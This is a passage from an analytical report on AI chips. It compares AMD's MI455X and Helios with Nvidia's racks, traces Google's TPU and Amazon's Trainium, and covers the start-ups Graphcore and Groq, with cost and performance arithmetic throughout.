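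AMD also changed where it put its software improvements. Most companies that run open models use vLLM or SGLang, two free programs that batch requests from many users and call the kernels. AMD used to keep its improvements in its own copy of vLLM. Customers had to find that copy, and it fell behind whenever somebody added a model or feature to the public version. In January 2026 AMD moved stable ROCm support into the public releases of vLLM, and daily test builds followed soon after.

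Fixes to vLLM and AMD's kernel library made one configuration of the large open model Kimi K2.5 up to 18 times faster in less than a month. All of the fixes were in the public version, so users benefited quickly, but a gain that large also means the starting point was very poor. A better sign came in mid-2026, when AMD's MI355X caught up with Nvidia's B200 on MiniMax M3, another open model.

AMD even got some of its code into NIXL, an open Nvidia library that moves data between machines during inference. AMD had been maintaining a separate copy, although Nvidia's engineers said in early 2026 that they would accept AMD's changes. They merged the first change in June, after AMD showed that it did not affect Nvidia's chips.

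In 2024, SemiAnalysis put AMD's chance of success at zero. In July 2026, Shan and colleagues wrote that AMD now had "a great chance of success", but they also listed many faults.

### Optimisations that failed in combination

Providers of large models now often run prefill and decode on separate machines, which is called disaggregated serving. The prefill machine has to send the decode machine the key-value cache, which is about 290 megabytes for an 8,192-token prompt to DeepSeek-R1. A 400-gigabit link can carry that in about 6 milliseconds. The hard part is writing software that routes each request and sends the cache while both machines keep working.

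A second technique spreads mixture-of-experts models across more chips. Each layer of these models contains many small networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts per layer. With 64 chips instead of 8, each chip holds 4 of them instead of 32, which leaves more memory for the caches of other users' conversations. Each expert also receives tokens from more users at once, so the chip does more computation with each weight it reads. But the chips have to exchange tokens constantly. Nvidia reports up to 2.28 times the output per GPU with this technique.

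According to Shan and colleagues, open software that combines the two techniques on Nvidia's chips first appeared in early 2024. AMD's first public version followed about two years later, in January 2026. By then most providers of leading models were using such systems, so AMD had caught up on single servers just as the largest customers were moving beyond them.

AMD's engineers had most of the separate pieces working, but combinations of them often failed. For example, DeepSeek-R1 scored above 95% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, when it ran on disaggregated AMD machines. Until AMD fixed the fault in March 2026, the score fell to nearly zero when the operator also gave each chip the attention calculations for its own share of the conversations.

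Another bug was still open in July. With the model's experts spread across chips, DeepSeek-R1 scored about 94% on GSM8K at every batch size SemiAnalysis tried except one. When the decode machines handled 64 requests at once, the score dropped to about 80%, more than tripling the share of wrong answers. AMD said the cause was rare rounding problems, triggered only at that batch size, in the kernels that compress numbers into fewer bits. It declined to prioritize a fix.

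A fourteen-point drop on a school test is more serious than it may look, because this kind of fault is hard for a customer to catch. Nothing crashes, and the answers read fluently. The batch size changes as users arrive and leave, so a service could pass its tests at 32 and 128 requests and then give worse answers whenever traffic reached 64. An earlier form of the same problem produced fluent nonsense and a score of zero until AMD patched it in June.

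Testing everything is difficult because the number of combinations grows quickly. Six optimisations that an operator can each turn on or off give 64 combinations. With ten models and eight batch sizes, that becomes 5,120 tests, many of which need several servers. Nvidia has the same problem, but it has far more test machines, and thousands of outside users report faults to it.

AMD's engineers complained most about the shortage of stable test machines. The company relied partly on temporary rentals, which moved from one cloud provider to another. A change can't be added to vLLM until it passes the compulsory tests. In July, managers took machines away from AMD's vLLM team while it was trying to make 90% of Nvidia's compulsory tests compulsory for AMD too, and the team missed its target. AMD was adding 2,000 GPUs that month and planned to add 6,000 more by the end of the year, but Shan and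 colleagues estimate that it would still have less than a tenth of Nvidia's stable capacity. Coding agents, which test their work on real chips, were adding to the demand for test machines.

This is a strange way for AMD to save money, given its profit of $3.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Renting 10,000 more GPUs at an assumed $3 an hour each would cost about $260 million a year. AMD may have preferred to sell scarce chips to customers, but it also lost sales because of faults in its software.

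### Helios against Vera Rubin

AMD launched the MI455X on 23 July 2026 together with Helios, its first rack-scale system. A Helios rack connects 72 MI455X GPUs and 18 server processors, and every GPU can reach every other through a single switch (Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito, 2026, *AMD's Instinct MI455X*). Helios's main competitor is Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which also has 72 GPUs. The figures below are the makers' specifications, and they are for whole racks unless stated otherwise.

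| | AMD Helios | Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 31.1 terabytes | 20.7 terabytes |
| Memory bandwidth, trillion bytes a second | 1,680 | 1,580 |
| Peak 8-bit speed, quadrillion operations a second | 1,440 | 1,260 |
| Network inside the rack, per GPU in each direction | 1,800 gigabytes a second | 1,800 gigabytes a second |
| Network out of the rack, per GPU in each direction | 200 or 300 gigabytes a second | 200 gigabytes a second |

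Memory is AMD's clearest advantage. The additional 10.4 terabytes could hold the caches for about 240 more 128,000-token conversations with Llama 3 70B, based on Patel and Singh's calculation of 43 gigabytes each. AMD fits 12 stacks of memory around each chip, compared with Nvidia's 8. But AMD's lead in bandwidth is only 6%, because Nvidia responded by ordering memory that runs 40% faster per connection. Suppliers struggled to make this memory, which delayed Rubin.

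AMD's lead in arithmetic speed depends on which figures one compares. *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Burke, 2026) reports AMD's claim of 15% more 4-bit speed, which compares Helios's 2.9 quintillion operations a second with 2.5 quintillion for Nvidia's rack. Nvidia also advertises 3.6 quintillion for inference, a figure that relies on compressing data inside the chip and puts Nvidia ahead. *AMD's Helios beats Nvidia on memory at rack level and on compute* (Amir, 2026) credits AMD with a lead in memory for the whole rack, but a lead in arithmetic only for the single GPU.

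AMD claims 50% more bandwidth out of the rack than Nvidia, but reaching that figure requires three network cards per GPU. Shan and colleagues expect most customers to buy two, which would give the two companies' racks equal outgoing bandwidth.

According to its footnotes, AMD also calculated most of its published comparisons from specifications or modelled them, including the figures for tokens per GPU. One measured result has appeared since. Hart (2026), in *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar*, reports that the MI455X produced 21,333 tokens a second per GPU with DeepSeek-R1 in MLPerf in November, which AMD puts at up to 30% above Nvidia's published result for Vera Rubin. The result comes from MLPerf's "offline" test, in which all the requests are available at the start and the system can batch them freely. This test measures total output well and favours a chip with a lot of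 memory, but it does not measure how quickly each user would get an answer. AMD also claims up to 30% more tokens per dollar, a figure that depends on the prices it assumes.

### Cables, retimers and a new instruction set

AMD had trouble building Helios racks in quantity. Each rack's internal network uses 10,368 pairs of copper wires, and signals weaken as they travel along them. Nvidia's chips can send a signal through the whole backplane without help, but as many as 85% of the links in AMD's rack need a retimer, a small chip that reads the weakened signal and sends out a clean copy. Shan and colleagues count more than 550 retimers per rack. Each one uses power, adds cost and needs tuning during assembly.

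Loose cables inside the trays add more work. AMD took the cable design from Nvidia's earlier racks, where it had caused so many production problems that Nvidia designed Vera Rubin without the cables. By the time Nvidia announced the change, AMD could no longer copy it.

AMD does not make its own switch for the rack either. It uses 12 Broadcom Ethernet switches, each with 512 lanes. Every GPU connects to every switch through six lanes, so the 72 GPUs use 432 lanes on each switch and leave about a sixth idle. Shilov (2026) warned in *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects* that Ethernet might hold back performance, though AMD's MLPerf result suggests that any slowdown is not severe, at least in offline work. Using a standard switch saved AMD the cost of designing one and may give customers a choice of suppliers later, but for now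 only Broadcom sells one fast enough.

The MI455X also has a new instruction set. The chip runs threads in groups of 32, as Nvidia's chips do, rather than 64 as its predecessor did. A new circuit copies tiles from main memory straight into the fast memory beside the arithmetic units, much like one Nvidia introduced with the H100. These changes should eventually make it easier to adapt kernels designed for Nvidia's chips. In the short term, though, AMD's engineers had to rewrite the kernels they had spent two years improving and support both generations at once. Nvidia's Rubin, by contrast, uses nearly the same instructions as its predecessor.

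The new software was far from ready at the launch. PyTorch's developers had accepted basic support for the MI455X only that month, and that support needed a version of ROCm that AMD had not yet released. The SGLang team produced a daily build for the chip but had no machine to test it on, and the build could not spread a model's experts across chips. AMD had planned automated tests of vLLM and SGLang on the MI455X by the July launch but postponed them to October.

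### Shipments and orders by November 2026

AMD began shipping the MI455X in volume in the third quarter of 2026. Kovar reports that Su said in November that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had their first Helios racks running and were using them for their latest models. That is better evidence than a specification, but Su did not say how many racks were running. *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장"* (박, 2026) also cites a Reuters report that Meta was still testing early systems. These companies can also work around faults that would stop a smaller customer. Anthropic's head of compute said he had used Claude over a weekend to get the company's inference software running on AMD's chips.

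Some of these orders are stronger evidence of AMD's progress than others. OpenAI and Meta receive AMD shares if they buy enough. Most of Meta's orders are for a reduced MI455X with half the computing silicon and about a third of the memory, which Meta's recommendation teams chose for ranking content. Shan and colleagues say that Meta's main language-model group does not want this version. Microsoft's return may be stronger evidence, because it had dropped AMD after using the MI300X, though Shan and colleagues believe that most of its racks are for OpenAI. AMD is still adjusting the range. *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in November the company announced the MI450X, which has less memory but keeps Helios's throughput.

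AMD forecast fourth-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, 66% more than a year earlier (杨, 2026, in *AMD苏姿丰：预计Helios机柜的交付将在四季度放量*), as Dell, HPE, Lenovo and others began to ship Helios. The total includes server processors, which are also selling very well. AMD expected its gross margin to fall from 56% to about 55%, compared with Nvidia's 74.8%. Su visited suppliers in Taiwan and said AMD had secured the wafers, packaging and memory it needed to expand (Wheatley, 2026, in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*).

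An analyst asked Su about the roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD systems that customers plan to install in 2027. She replied that AMD knew which data centres the GPUs would go to and was planning the power and buildings with its customers. Su also expects total revenue to grow by more than 80% that year, according to 박. Growth of 80% would bring revenue to a little over $90 billion, less than Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026 alone.

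## Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium

Google built the TPU for its own use, so at first it had to persuade only its own engineers to adopt it, while AMD and Intel had to persuade other companies to leave Nvidia. Google installed its first TPUs in 2015 and began renting them to outsiders in 2018. By the end of 2025 it held AI computing power equal to about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's total, and TPUs supplied almost 4 million of that, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

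### A chip for voice search

Google's engineers had discussed specialised chips since 2006 but always decided against them, because the few programs that could use one could run on spare servers at almost no cost. In 2013 they projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the speech-recognition networks would double the computing that Google's data centres needed. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes how Google then designed, built and installed a chip for inference in 15 months. Google kept buying GPUs for training.

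The centre of the first TPU is a systolic array, a grid of 256 rows and 256 columns of cells. Each cell holds one 8-bit weight and does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. The 65,536 cells run at 700 million cycles a second, so the grid can do up to 92 trillion operations a second.

For example, suppose a two-by-two grid holds the weights 2 and 3 in its top row and 4 and 5 in its bottom row, and the inputs are 10 and 1.

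1. The 10 enters the top-left cell, which multiplies it by 2 and passes the result, 20, down.
2. The 1 enters the bottom-left cell, which multiplies it by 4, adds the 20 from above and sends out 24. Meanwhile the 10 moves right, and the top-right cell multiplies it by 3 and passes 30 down.
3. The 1 moves right to the bottom-right cell, which multiplies it by 5, adds the 30 and sends out 35.

The next list of inputs follows one cycle behind the first, so once the grid is full, every cell works in every cycle. Each of the 65,536 cells uses an input in each cycle, but the chip reads only 256 numbers from its buffer, because each number passes through 256 cells. This saves energy, because reading a large on-chip memory takes much more energy than the arithmetic does.

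The grid sits idle when the next set of weights hasn't arrived. A full set is 64 kilobytes, and the first TPU's memory delivered 34 billion bytes a second, so loading one took about 1,350 cycles. The grid takes in one list of inputs per cycle, so to stay busy it needed about 1,350 lists for each set of weights. One of Google's main networks ran in batches of 200, which should have kept the grid active about 15% of the time, and Jouppi and colleagues measured 12.7%.

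### The 2017 comparison

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with two chips Google was using in the same data centres: an 18-core Intel Haswell server processor and Nvidia's K80, a card with two GPU chips. They ran six neural networks that represented 95% of Google's inference demand. The figures below are per chip.

| | Intel Haswell | Nvidia K80 | TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, trillion operations a second | 2.6 (8-bit) | 2.8 (32-bit) | 92 (8-bit) |
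| Memory bandwidth, billion bytes a second | 51 | 160 | 34 |
| Power when busy, watts | 145 | 98 | 40 |
| Measured speed, all six networks counted equally | 1 | 1.1 | 14.5 |
| Measured speed, weighted by Google's actual use | 1 | 1.9 | 29.2 |

The speedups varied widely around these averages. The TPU was 71 times as fast as the Haswell processor on one image network. It was no faster than the K80 on one recurrent network, an older type common in speech and translation, because it spent most of its time waiting for weights to load.

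Much of the gap came from limits on response time. The developers of one network needed 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds. To meet that limit, the K80 had to use batches of 16 and gave about 13,500 answers a second, 37% of its maximum. The TPU could use batches of 200 and gave 225,000 answers a second, 80% of its maximum.

The K80 was easy to beat. Its basic design dated from 2012, it had no fast 8-bit mode, and Google ran it below its top clock speed because the extra heat would have meant fewer cards per server. Nvidia replied in April 2017 that its newer P40 card could do twice as much inference as the TPU within a 10-millisecond limit. But the P40 came out more than a year after Google had installed its first TPUs, and Jouppi and colleagues estimated that the TPU would have been about three times as fast with the K80's type of memory.

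Google did not publish what it paid for any of the chips and used power as a stand-in for cost. A TPU server did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as a K80 server, which is good evidence that the design was efficient but weaker evidence of how much money Google saved.

### Why Google had little software to move

The TPU could not run CUDA programs, and almost nobody outside Google knew how to program it. This did little harm because Google owned the programs it needed to run. The model code for the six networks was about 5,600 lines in TensorFlow, Google's own framework. The same code could run on a GPU or a TPU, so a team that disliked the TPU could go back.

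Google's compiler, XLA (Accelerated Linear Algebra), automates most of the work that CUDA programmers do by hand. It receives the whole model as a graph of operations and merges neighbouring ones so intermediate results stay on the chip. It then cuts the matrices into tiles that fit the grid. The TPU has no automatic cache, so XLA also sets in advance when to fetch each tile and where to keep it. In 2018 Google researchers added JAX, a framework that uses XLA to compile ordinary-looking Python for a TPU, GPU or CPU. Researchers can also mark how to split a matrix across many chips, and XLA adds the data transfers between them.

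This works best when the sizes are regular and known in advance. A 600-by-600 matrix needs nine tiles on a 256-wide grid, and about 39% of the cells in those tiles do nothing useful. If the input length changes, the operator has to pad the input to a standard size or recompile the program. Researchers who invent unusual operations may still have to write TPU kernels by hand.

Google could accept these limits because it chose the models, wrote the compiler and designed the next chip. Its compiler engineers knew years ahead which models a new TPU would have to run, while AMD and Intel had to support whatever outside developers had written for CUDA.

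The second TPU, in 2017, could also train networks. Google gave it high-bandwidth memory, a 16-bit number format with the same range as 32-bit numbers, and direct links to neighbouring chips. Later TPUs sit in a three-dimensional grid whose opposite edges also connect, so each chip has six neighbours. Ironwood, the 2025 generation, links up to 9,216 chips this way, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. But data for a distant chip has to pass through many others, so Nvidia's switches are better suited to mixture-of-experts models, in which any chip may need to send tokens to any other.

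### The make-or-buy arithmetic

Google still had to pay for a new chip design every year or two. Whether that is worthwhile depends mainly on Nvidia's margin. At a gross margin of 75%, a chip priced at $100 costs $25 to make. If a design partner such as Broadcom takes a 50% margin on an equally good chip that also costs $25 to make, the buyer pays $50 and saves $50, which it can put toward its own design costs.

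The yearly volume this requires is easy to calculate. Let F be the yearly cost of design and software, P the price of Nvidia's chip, C the cost of making the in-house chip, m the partner's gross margin, and r the in-house chip's speed as a fraction of Nvidia's. To break even, the company must replace

N = F / (P − C / ((1 − m) × r))

Nvidia chips a year, which takes N / r of its own.

We can use Epoch AI's estimate of what a B200 costs to make, $6,400, for C and the bottom of Huang's price range, $30,000, for P. Suppose m is 50% and F is $1 billion, enough for 2,500 engineers at $300,000 each plus $250 million for design tools, licences and test chips. The table also shows a price of $27,000 because the largest cloud companies pay 5% to 10% less than smaller ones for Nvidia servers, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited by Epoch AI.

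| In-house chip's relative speed | Nvidia's price | Saving per Nvidia chip replaced | In-house chips needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | $30,000 | $17,200 | 58,000 |
| Equal | $27,000 | $14,200 | 70,000 |
| Half | $30,000 | $4,400 | 455,000 |
| Half | $27,000 | $1,400 | 1.4 million |

The volume needed to break even depends far more on the chip's speed than on the design budget. Doubling the budget doubles that volume, but halving the speed multiplies it by at least eight. Below about 43% of Nvidia's speed, no volume is enough at the higher price. The actual threshold is higher, because slower chips need more power, cabinets and network links to do the same work.

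Google's volumes are far higher than these. Epoch AI estimates from Broadcom's disclosures that Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion on TPU chips in 2025. Broadcom does not publish its margin on them, but if it is 50%, the chips cost a little over $6 billion to make. At a 75% margin, Nvidia would charge about $25 billion for chips that cost the same to make. That is roughly $12 billion more than Google spent, or twelve times the assumed cost of the design team.

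Google still bought a great deal from Nvidia, partly because its cloud customers asked for GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Google accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, or around $18 billion. That is probably more than Google paid for TPUs that year, although the Nvidia figure includes networking. One industry analyst, whom Epoch AI cites, said Google had to buy large numbers of GPUs because it could not get enough TPUs.

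Broadcom earns its margin by doing work that few companies can do well, such as designing the circuits that move data on and off the chip at high speed. Google has reportedly brought in MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, as a second partner, which should help Google bargain with Broadcom.

OpenAI is attempting the same thing without Google's decade of practice. In October 2025 it announced that it would design its own accelerators and that Broadcom would develop and install 10 gigawatts of them by the end of 2029. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, Epoch AI's figure for a B200 with its share of the server and network, that is around 5 million chips, or well over a million a year. That volume is ample if the chip is competitive. Like Google, OpenAI would have few programs to move, since it would mostly run its own models. The main risk is the chip's speed, because a first design only half as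 fast as Nvidia's would save little even at that volume.

### Annapurna Labs and Trainium

Amazon entered the chip business in January 2015 by buying Annapurna Labs, a small Israeli start-up, for reportedly about $350 million. One of its founders, Avigdor Willenz, later backed Habana, which Intel bought for nearly six times as much. Intel lost most of Habana's people within five years, but Annapurna's engineers stayed at Amazon. They first made chips that Amazon needed for its servers: Nitro, which handles networking and security, and Graviton, a general-purpose processor. They had a steady customer and a working production line before they turned to AI.

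Amazon's first AI chip, Inferentia, went into service in 2019 and did only inference. Trainium followed and became generally available in 2022. Like the TPU, it multiplies matrices in systolic arrays, but its arrays are smaller, at 128 by 128 cells, and separate circuits handle other operations. Amazon's compiler, Neuron, accepted models through Google's XLA compiler, so Amazon could reuse some of Google's work. Few customers used Trainium. Amazon had no large model of its own to run on the chip, and outside developers already had code written for CUDA.

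Trainium2, released in December 2024, had a buyer from the start. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) describes how Amazon expanded production for its own AI services and for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Amazon had agreed to invest $8 billion in Anthropic and built Project Rainier, a group of data centres with its main site in Indiana, for the company. By October 2025 nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running there. Each has about two thirds of an H100's peak 8-bit speed, so together they equalled around 330,000 H100s by that measure. Anthropic's engineers wrote low-level kernels for Trainium and advised Annapurna on later designs. Anthropic therefore gave Amazon most of the engineering skill and demand that Google had in-house.

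Trainium3 followed in December 2025. Each chip performs 2,517 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about half as many as Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, but Amazon links 144 chips in a system while Nvidia links 72, so the two systems have almost the same peak speed (Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator*). *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that a year later, Trainium3 beat that Nvidia system in performance per dollar on the InferenceX benchmark. A benchmark is a better test than a specification, but performance per dollar depends on price as well as engineering, and Amazon can charge less for Trainium because it does not pay Nvidia's margin.

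On 1 December 2026 Amazon introduced Trainium3SR to speed up decoding, the slow part of inference. Trainium3 handles prefill, then passes the conversation to a second chip, which does the decoding and keeps its data in fast on-chip memory. Dotson (2026), in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*, reports that Amazon's new open model, Ergo, produces 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with both chips. Ergo uses 55 billion of its weights for each token. At one byte per weight, 2,200 tokens a second would require reading 121 trillion bytes a second, about as much as 25 Trainium3 chips can read from their main memory. Techniques that check several guessed tokens at once can reduce this amount. Both speeds are Amazon's own figures, the higher one is a peak, and so far customers can use the system only in a limited preview.

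Trainium4 is due in the second half of 2027. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, AWS, said it would have ten times Trainium3's 4-bit speed, five times its memory bandwidth and twice its memory (Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). The tenfold figure is a flattering comparison, because Trainium3 is no faster in 4-bit arithmetic than in 8-bit. When Amazon first announced Trainium4, it promised a threefold gain in 8-bit speed.

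In the same speech, Garman said AWS would install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had said in October that AWS was installing an accelerator about every 14 seconds (Millward, 2026, in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*), which comes to about 2.25 million a year. If about 1 million of those are Nvidia's and the rest are Trainium, Amazon is already installing more of its own chips than Nvidia's. But a Rubin GPU has about seven times the peak 8-bit speed of a Trainium3. If all the Nvidia chips were Rubins and all the others Trainium3s, Trainium would supply only about 15% of the new computing power.

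Amazon's custom chips bring in more than $25 billion a year at the current rate, according to 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026). That total includes Graviton and Nitro, so it does not show how much Trainium earns. The Information's *Amazon Chases Google’s TPU Momentum With a Fast Inference Chip* still calls Amazon a laggard in AI chips.

### Selling to outside customers

Anthropic was also the customer that turned the TPU into a product for other companies. In October 2025 it agreed to use up to a million TPUs in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. Two months later Broadcom disclosed that Anthropic had ordered $21 billion of TPU racks directly from Broadcom. Anthropic already used JAX and had rented TPUs for years, so it had little code to port.

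Most other developers use PyTorch, so Google's control of its own software became a handicap. TensorFlow once looked like the standard framework, as Jassy recalled in October, but PyTorch is now much bigger. For years, PyTorch models ran on TPUs through an add-on that recorded their operations and passed them to XLA, and many were slow or needed changes. The TPU versions of the serving programs vLLM and SGLang relied on JAX.

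Google removed much of this obstacle in October 2026 with versions of both programs that work directly in PyTorch. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*, Meta, which created PyTorch, is using the new SGLang to serve models on TPUs in production, and most models need no rewriting. Meta has more engineers than almost any other customer, so a smaller company may find the move harder. But Meta builds its own tools around PyTorch and would probably not use TPUs for a live service if the PyTorch support were poor.

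Google has also begun to offer TPUs outside its own cloud. In July 2026 its executives said the TPU was starting to change from a cloud service into a hardware business, though Google was keeping most of the chips for itself (Ghoshal, 2026, in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). By late October customers could put TPU systems in their own data centres, and Google had agreements with Oracle and a newer provider, Crux AI, to offer them. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said then that it had over 100 significant TPU customers (Haranas, 2026, in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). Less than two weeks later, Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, put the number at nearly 100, including AI laboratories, trading firms, retailers and universities. Either number is far smaller than Nvidia's customer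 base, but a few of these customers are very large.

Google designed its newest TPUs partly for these buyers. In April 2026 it split the line into the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. In November it announced the 8tx and 8i Max, which are due in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, in *Google unveils two new specialised AI chips*). Both have x86 processor cores, which most companies' existing software needs. LeMagIT's *Puces IA* (2026) describes them as better suited to private data centres than to the cloud.

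Amazon is about a year behind Google in selling its chips outside its own cloud. In December 2025 it moved Annapurna out of AWS into a separate organisation that reports to Jassy, and it intends to offer Trainium outside AWS by the end of 2027, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026). OpenAI has already agreed, in February 2026, to use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity within AWS.

### A buyer's objections

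A company that writes its software for CUDA can rent Nvidia GPUs from dozens of providers and move if one raises its prices. Until 2026 a TPU user could rent only from Google, and a Trainium user still depends on Amazon. The agreements with Oracle and Crux AI and the option of owning the hardware reduce TPU users' dependence on Google. But Google still decides how many TPUs go to outsiders, and it also needs them for its own products.

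TPUs and Trainium are also harder to learn about. Google published its paper on the first TPU two years after installing the chip, and it has not released the part of XLA that produces TPU instructions. Programmers with an obscure problem will find far fewer forum posts about it than CUDA users would. Both companies now offer languages for writing kernels, Google's Pallas and Amazon's NKI, and the largest customers can ask the chip's designers for help. Small companies and universities get the least help, which is consistent with the TPU's small share of the chips named in research papers.

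The hardest objection to answer is that the buyer depends on a competitor. Google's Gemini models compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and Amazon now has Ergo. A supplier in that position learns how much computing its rivals plan to use, and could favour itself when chips are scarce. Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded by using or ordering chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, so that no single supplier could stop their work. But each additional platform needs its own kernels and tests, and only a very large company can afford to develop them for several platforms.

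Google also has a smaller cost advantage over Nvidia when it sells TPUs to others than when it uses them itself. Suppose an Nvidia chip sells for 100 and Google pays Broadcom 50 for an equally good one. To earn a 30% margin, Google would have to charge customers about 71. Nvidia could match that price by cutting its gross margin from 75% to 65%, but it would have to cut its margin to 50% to match the 50 that Google itself pays.

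## Three start-ups: Graphcore, Groq and Cerebras

Google and Amazon could put their chips to work in their own data centres. Graphcore, Groq and Cerebras, which all started in 2016, had no guaranteed use for theirs, so each needed a chip that did something Nvidia's could not. All three kept a model's weights in memory on the chip itself, instead of in high-bandwidth memory beside it.

On-chip memory, or SRAM, is much faster and uses far less energy because the data sits next to the arithmetic circuits. But it takes up a lot of space because each bit needs six transistors, compared with one transistor and a capacitor in high-bandwidth memory. The 44 gigabytes on Cerebras's current chip use about 2.1 trillion of its 4 trillion transistors. The table compares the three designs with Nvidia's H100, using the 140 gigabytes of weights in Llama 3 70B.

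| | Graphcore Mk2 (2020) | Groq's first chip (2020) | Cerebras WSE-3 (2024) | Nvidia H100 (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights | 0.9 gigabytes, on chip | 0.23 gigabytes, on chip | 44 gigabytes, on chip | 80 gigabytes, beside the chip |
| Bandwidth, trillion bytes a second | 47.5 | 80 | 21,000 | 3.35 |
| Chips needed to hold Llama 3 70B | 156 | 609 | 4 | 2 |

Better manufacturing has not increased SRAM capacity much, because SRAM now shrinks far less than arithmetic circuits do. Cerebras's previous chip, from 2021, already had 40 gigabytes. Nvidia increased its high-bandwidth memory from 80 gigabytes on the H100 to 288 on Rubin in four years.

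### Graphcore

Graphcore, based in Bristol, England, called its chip the Intelligence Processing Unit. The 2020 version had 1,472 cores, each with about 600 kilobytes of memory that only that core could use directly. All the cores calculated with their own data, waited for the slowest to finish, exchanged results and began the next step. Graphcore's software, Poplar, determined in advance where each number would be stored and when it would be moved.

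This suited small models, especially irregular ones that GPUs handle poorly, such as networks that analyse molecules or social connections. ResNet-50, a standard image network, has about 25 million weights and takes up 50 megabytes. Google's BERT-Large, a leading language model of 2018, takes up 680 megabytes, so it just fitted on a chip with 900 megabytes of memory.

Models then grew too large for the chip's memory. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion weights, which took up 350 gigabytes. Training typically needs about 16 bytes per weight, because the system also stores adjustments and running averages. For GPT-3 that would have been 2.8 terabytes, or the memory of more than 3,000 Graphcore chips. Customers could keep some of the data in ordinary server memory outside the chip, which was much slower than Nvidia's high-bandwidth memory, or spread the model over hundreds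 of chips and wait for the network. Simon Knowles, one of Graphcore's founders, argued in 2021 that adding 40 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory would triple the cost of a packaged chip. He may have been right, but customers with large models were willing to pay the higher price.

Graphcore also had to persuade customers to adopt its software, Poplar. Poplar could run PyTorch models, but developers often had to decide how to split a model across chips, and they could not use existing CUDA kernels. Microsoft invested in Graphcore and offered its chips on Azure from 2019, but the arrangement did not last.

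Investors put about $700 million into Graphcore and valued it at $2.77 billion in December 2020. In 2022 its revenue fell by almost half to $2.7 million, and it lost $204.6 million before tax, or about $76 for every dollar of sales. The Japanese investment group SoftBank bought it in July 2024, reportedly for about $600 million. That was less than investors had put in and less than a third of what Intel had paid for Habana.

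### Groq

Jonathan Ross, who had started Google's first TPU as a side project, founded Groq in California. He removed almost everything that makes a processor's timing unpredictable. On an ordinary processor, reading a number is quick if it is in the cache and slow if it is not, so the hardware has to check whether data has arrived. Groq's chip has no cache. If a result leaves one circuit at cycle 100 and takes 12 cycles to reach the next, the compiler schedules the next operation for cycle 112, so the hardware doesn't need to check. The compiler also schedules transfers between chips, which lets hundreds of chips work in step.

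Short, predictable delays between chips matter because a model generates tokens one after another. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers. If an operator splits every layer between chips, the chips usually have to exchange results twice per layer, or 160 times per token. If each exchange took 10 microseconds, communication alone would take 1.6 milliseconds per token and limit each user to 625 tokens a second. At 1 microsecond, the limit would be 6,250.

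Groq found few buyers until chatbots created demand for fast answers. In early 2024 it let the public try Llama 2 70B at about 300 tokens a second, several times the speed of most GPU services. This took 576 chips, with the weights compressed to fit. Groq then concentrated on a cloud service, where customers paid for tokens instead of hardware, and by September 2025 it had more than 2 million registered developers. That month it raised $750 million at a valuation of $6.9 billion. Earlier that year, however, it had reportedly cut its 2025 revenue forecast from over $2 billion to $500 million.

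On 24 December 2025 Groq announced that it had licensed its inference technology to Nvidia on a non-exclusive basis. Ross, Groq's president Sunny Madra and other employees moved to Nvidia. Groq kept its cloud service and remained independent under its former finance chief, Simon Edwards. The announcement gave no price, but press reports put it at about $20 billion, nearly three times Groq's valuation three months earlier.

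TechRadar's *Nvidia paid $20 billion for SRAM decode* describes Nvidia's deal with Groq as a licence, while 권 (2026), in *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격*, calls it a purchase of Groq's assets. The deal was legally a licence, but it was close to a takeover in practice, since about 90% of Groq's staff reportedly went to Nvidia. Regulators have taken an interest in the choice to structure it as a licence.

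Nvidia brought the technology to market quickly. In March 2026 it announced the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 chips with 500 megabytes of on-chip memory each, to work alongside its Vera Rubin racks. The Rubin GPUs process the prompt and, during decode, handle attention, the step that reads the key-value cache. The Groq chips handle the layers that hold most of the weights. Each user's growing cache therefore stays in Rubin's large memory, and the Groq chips need room only for weights. Even so, a model with a trillion weights would fill about eight LPX racks at one byte per weight.

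Nvidia had originally planned to specialise at the other end of the process, prefill. According to Tom's Hardware, it designed a GPU with cheaper memory for this stage, the Rubin CPX, but then cancelled it.

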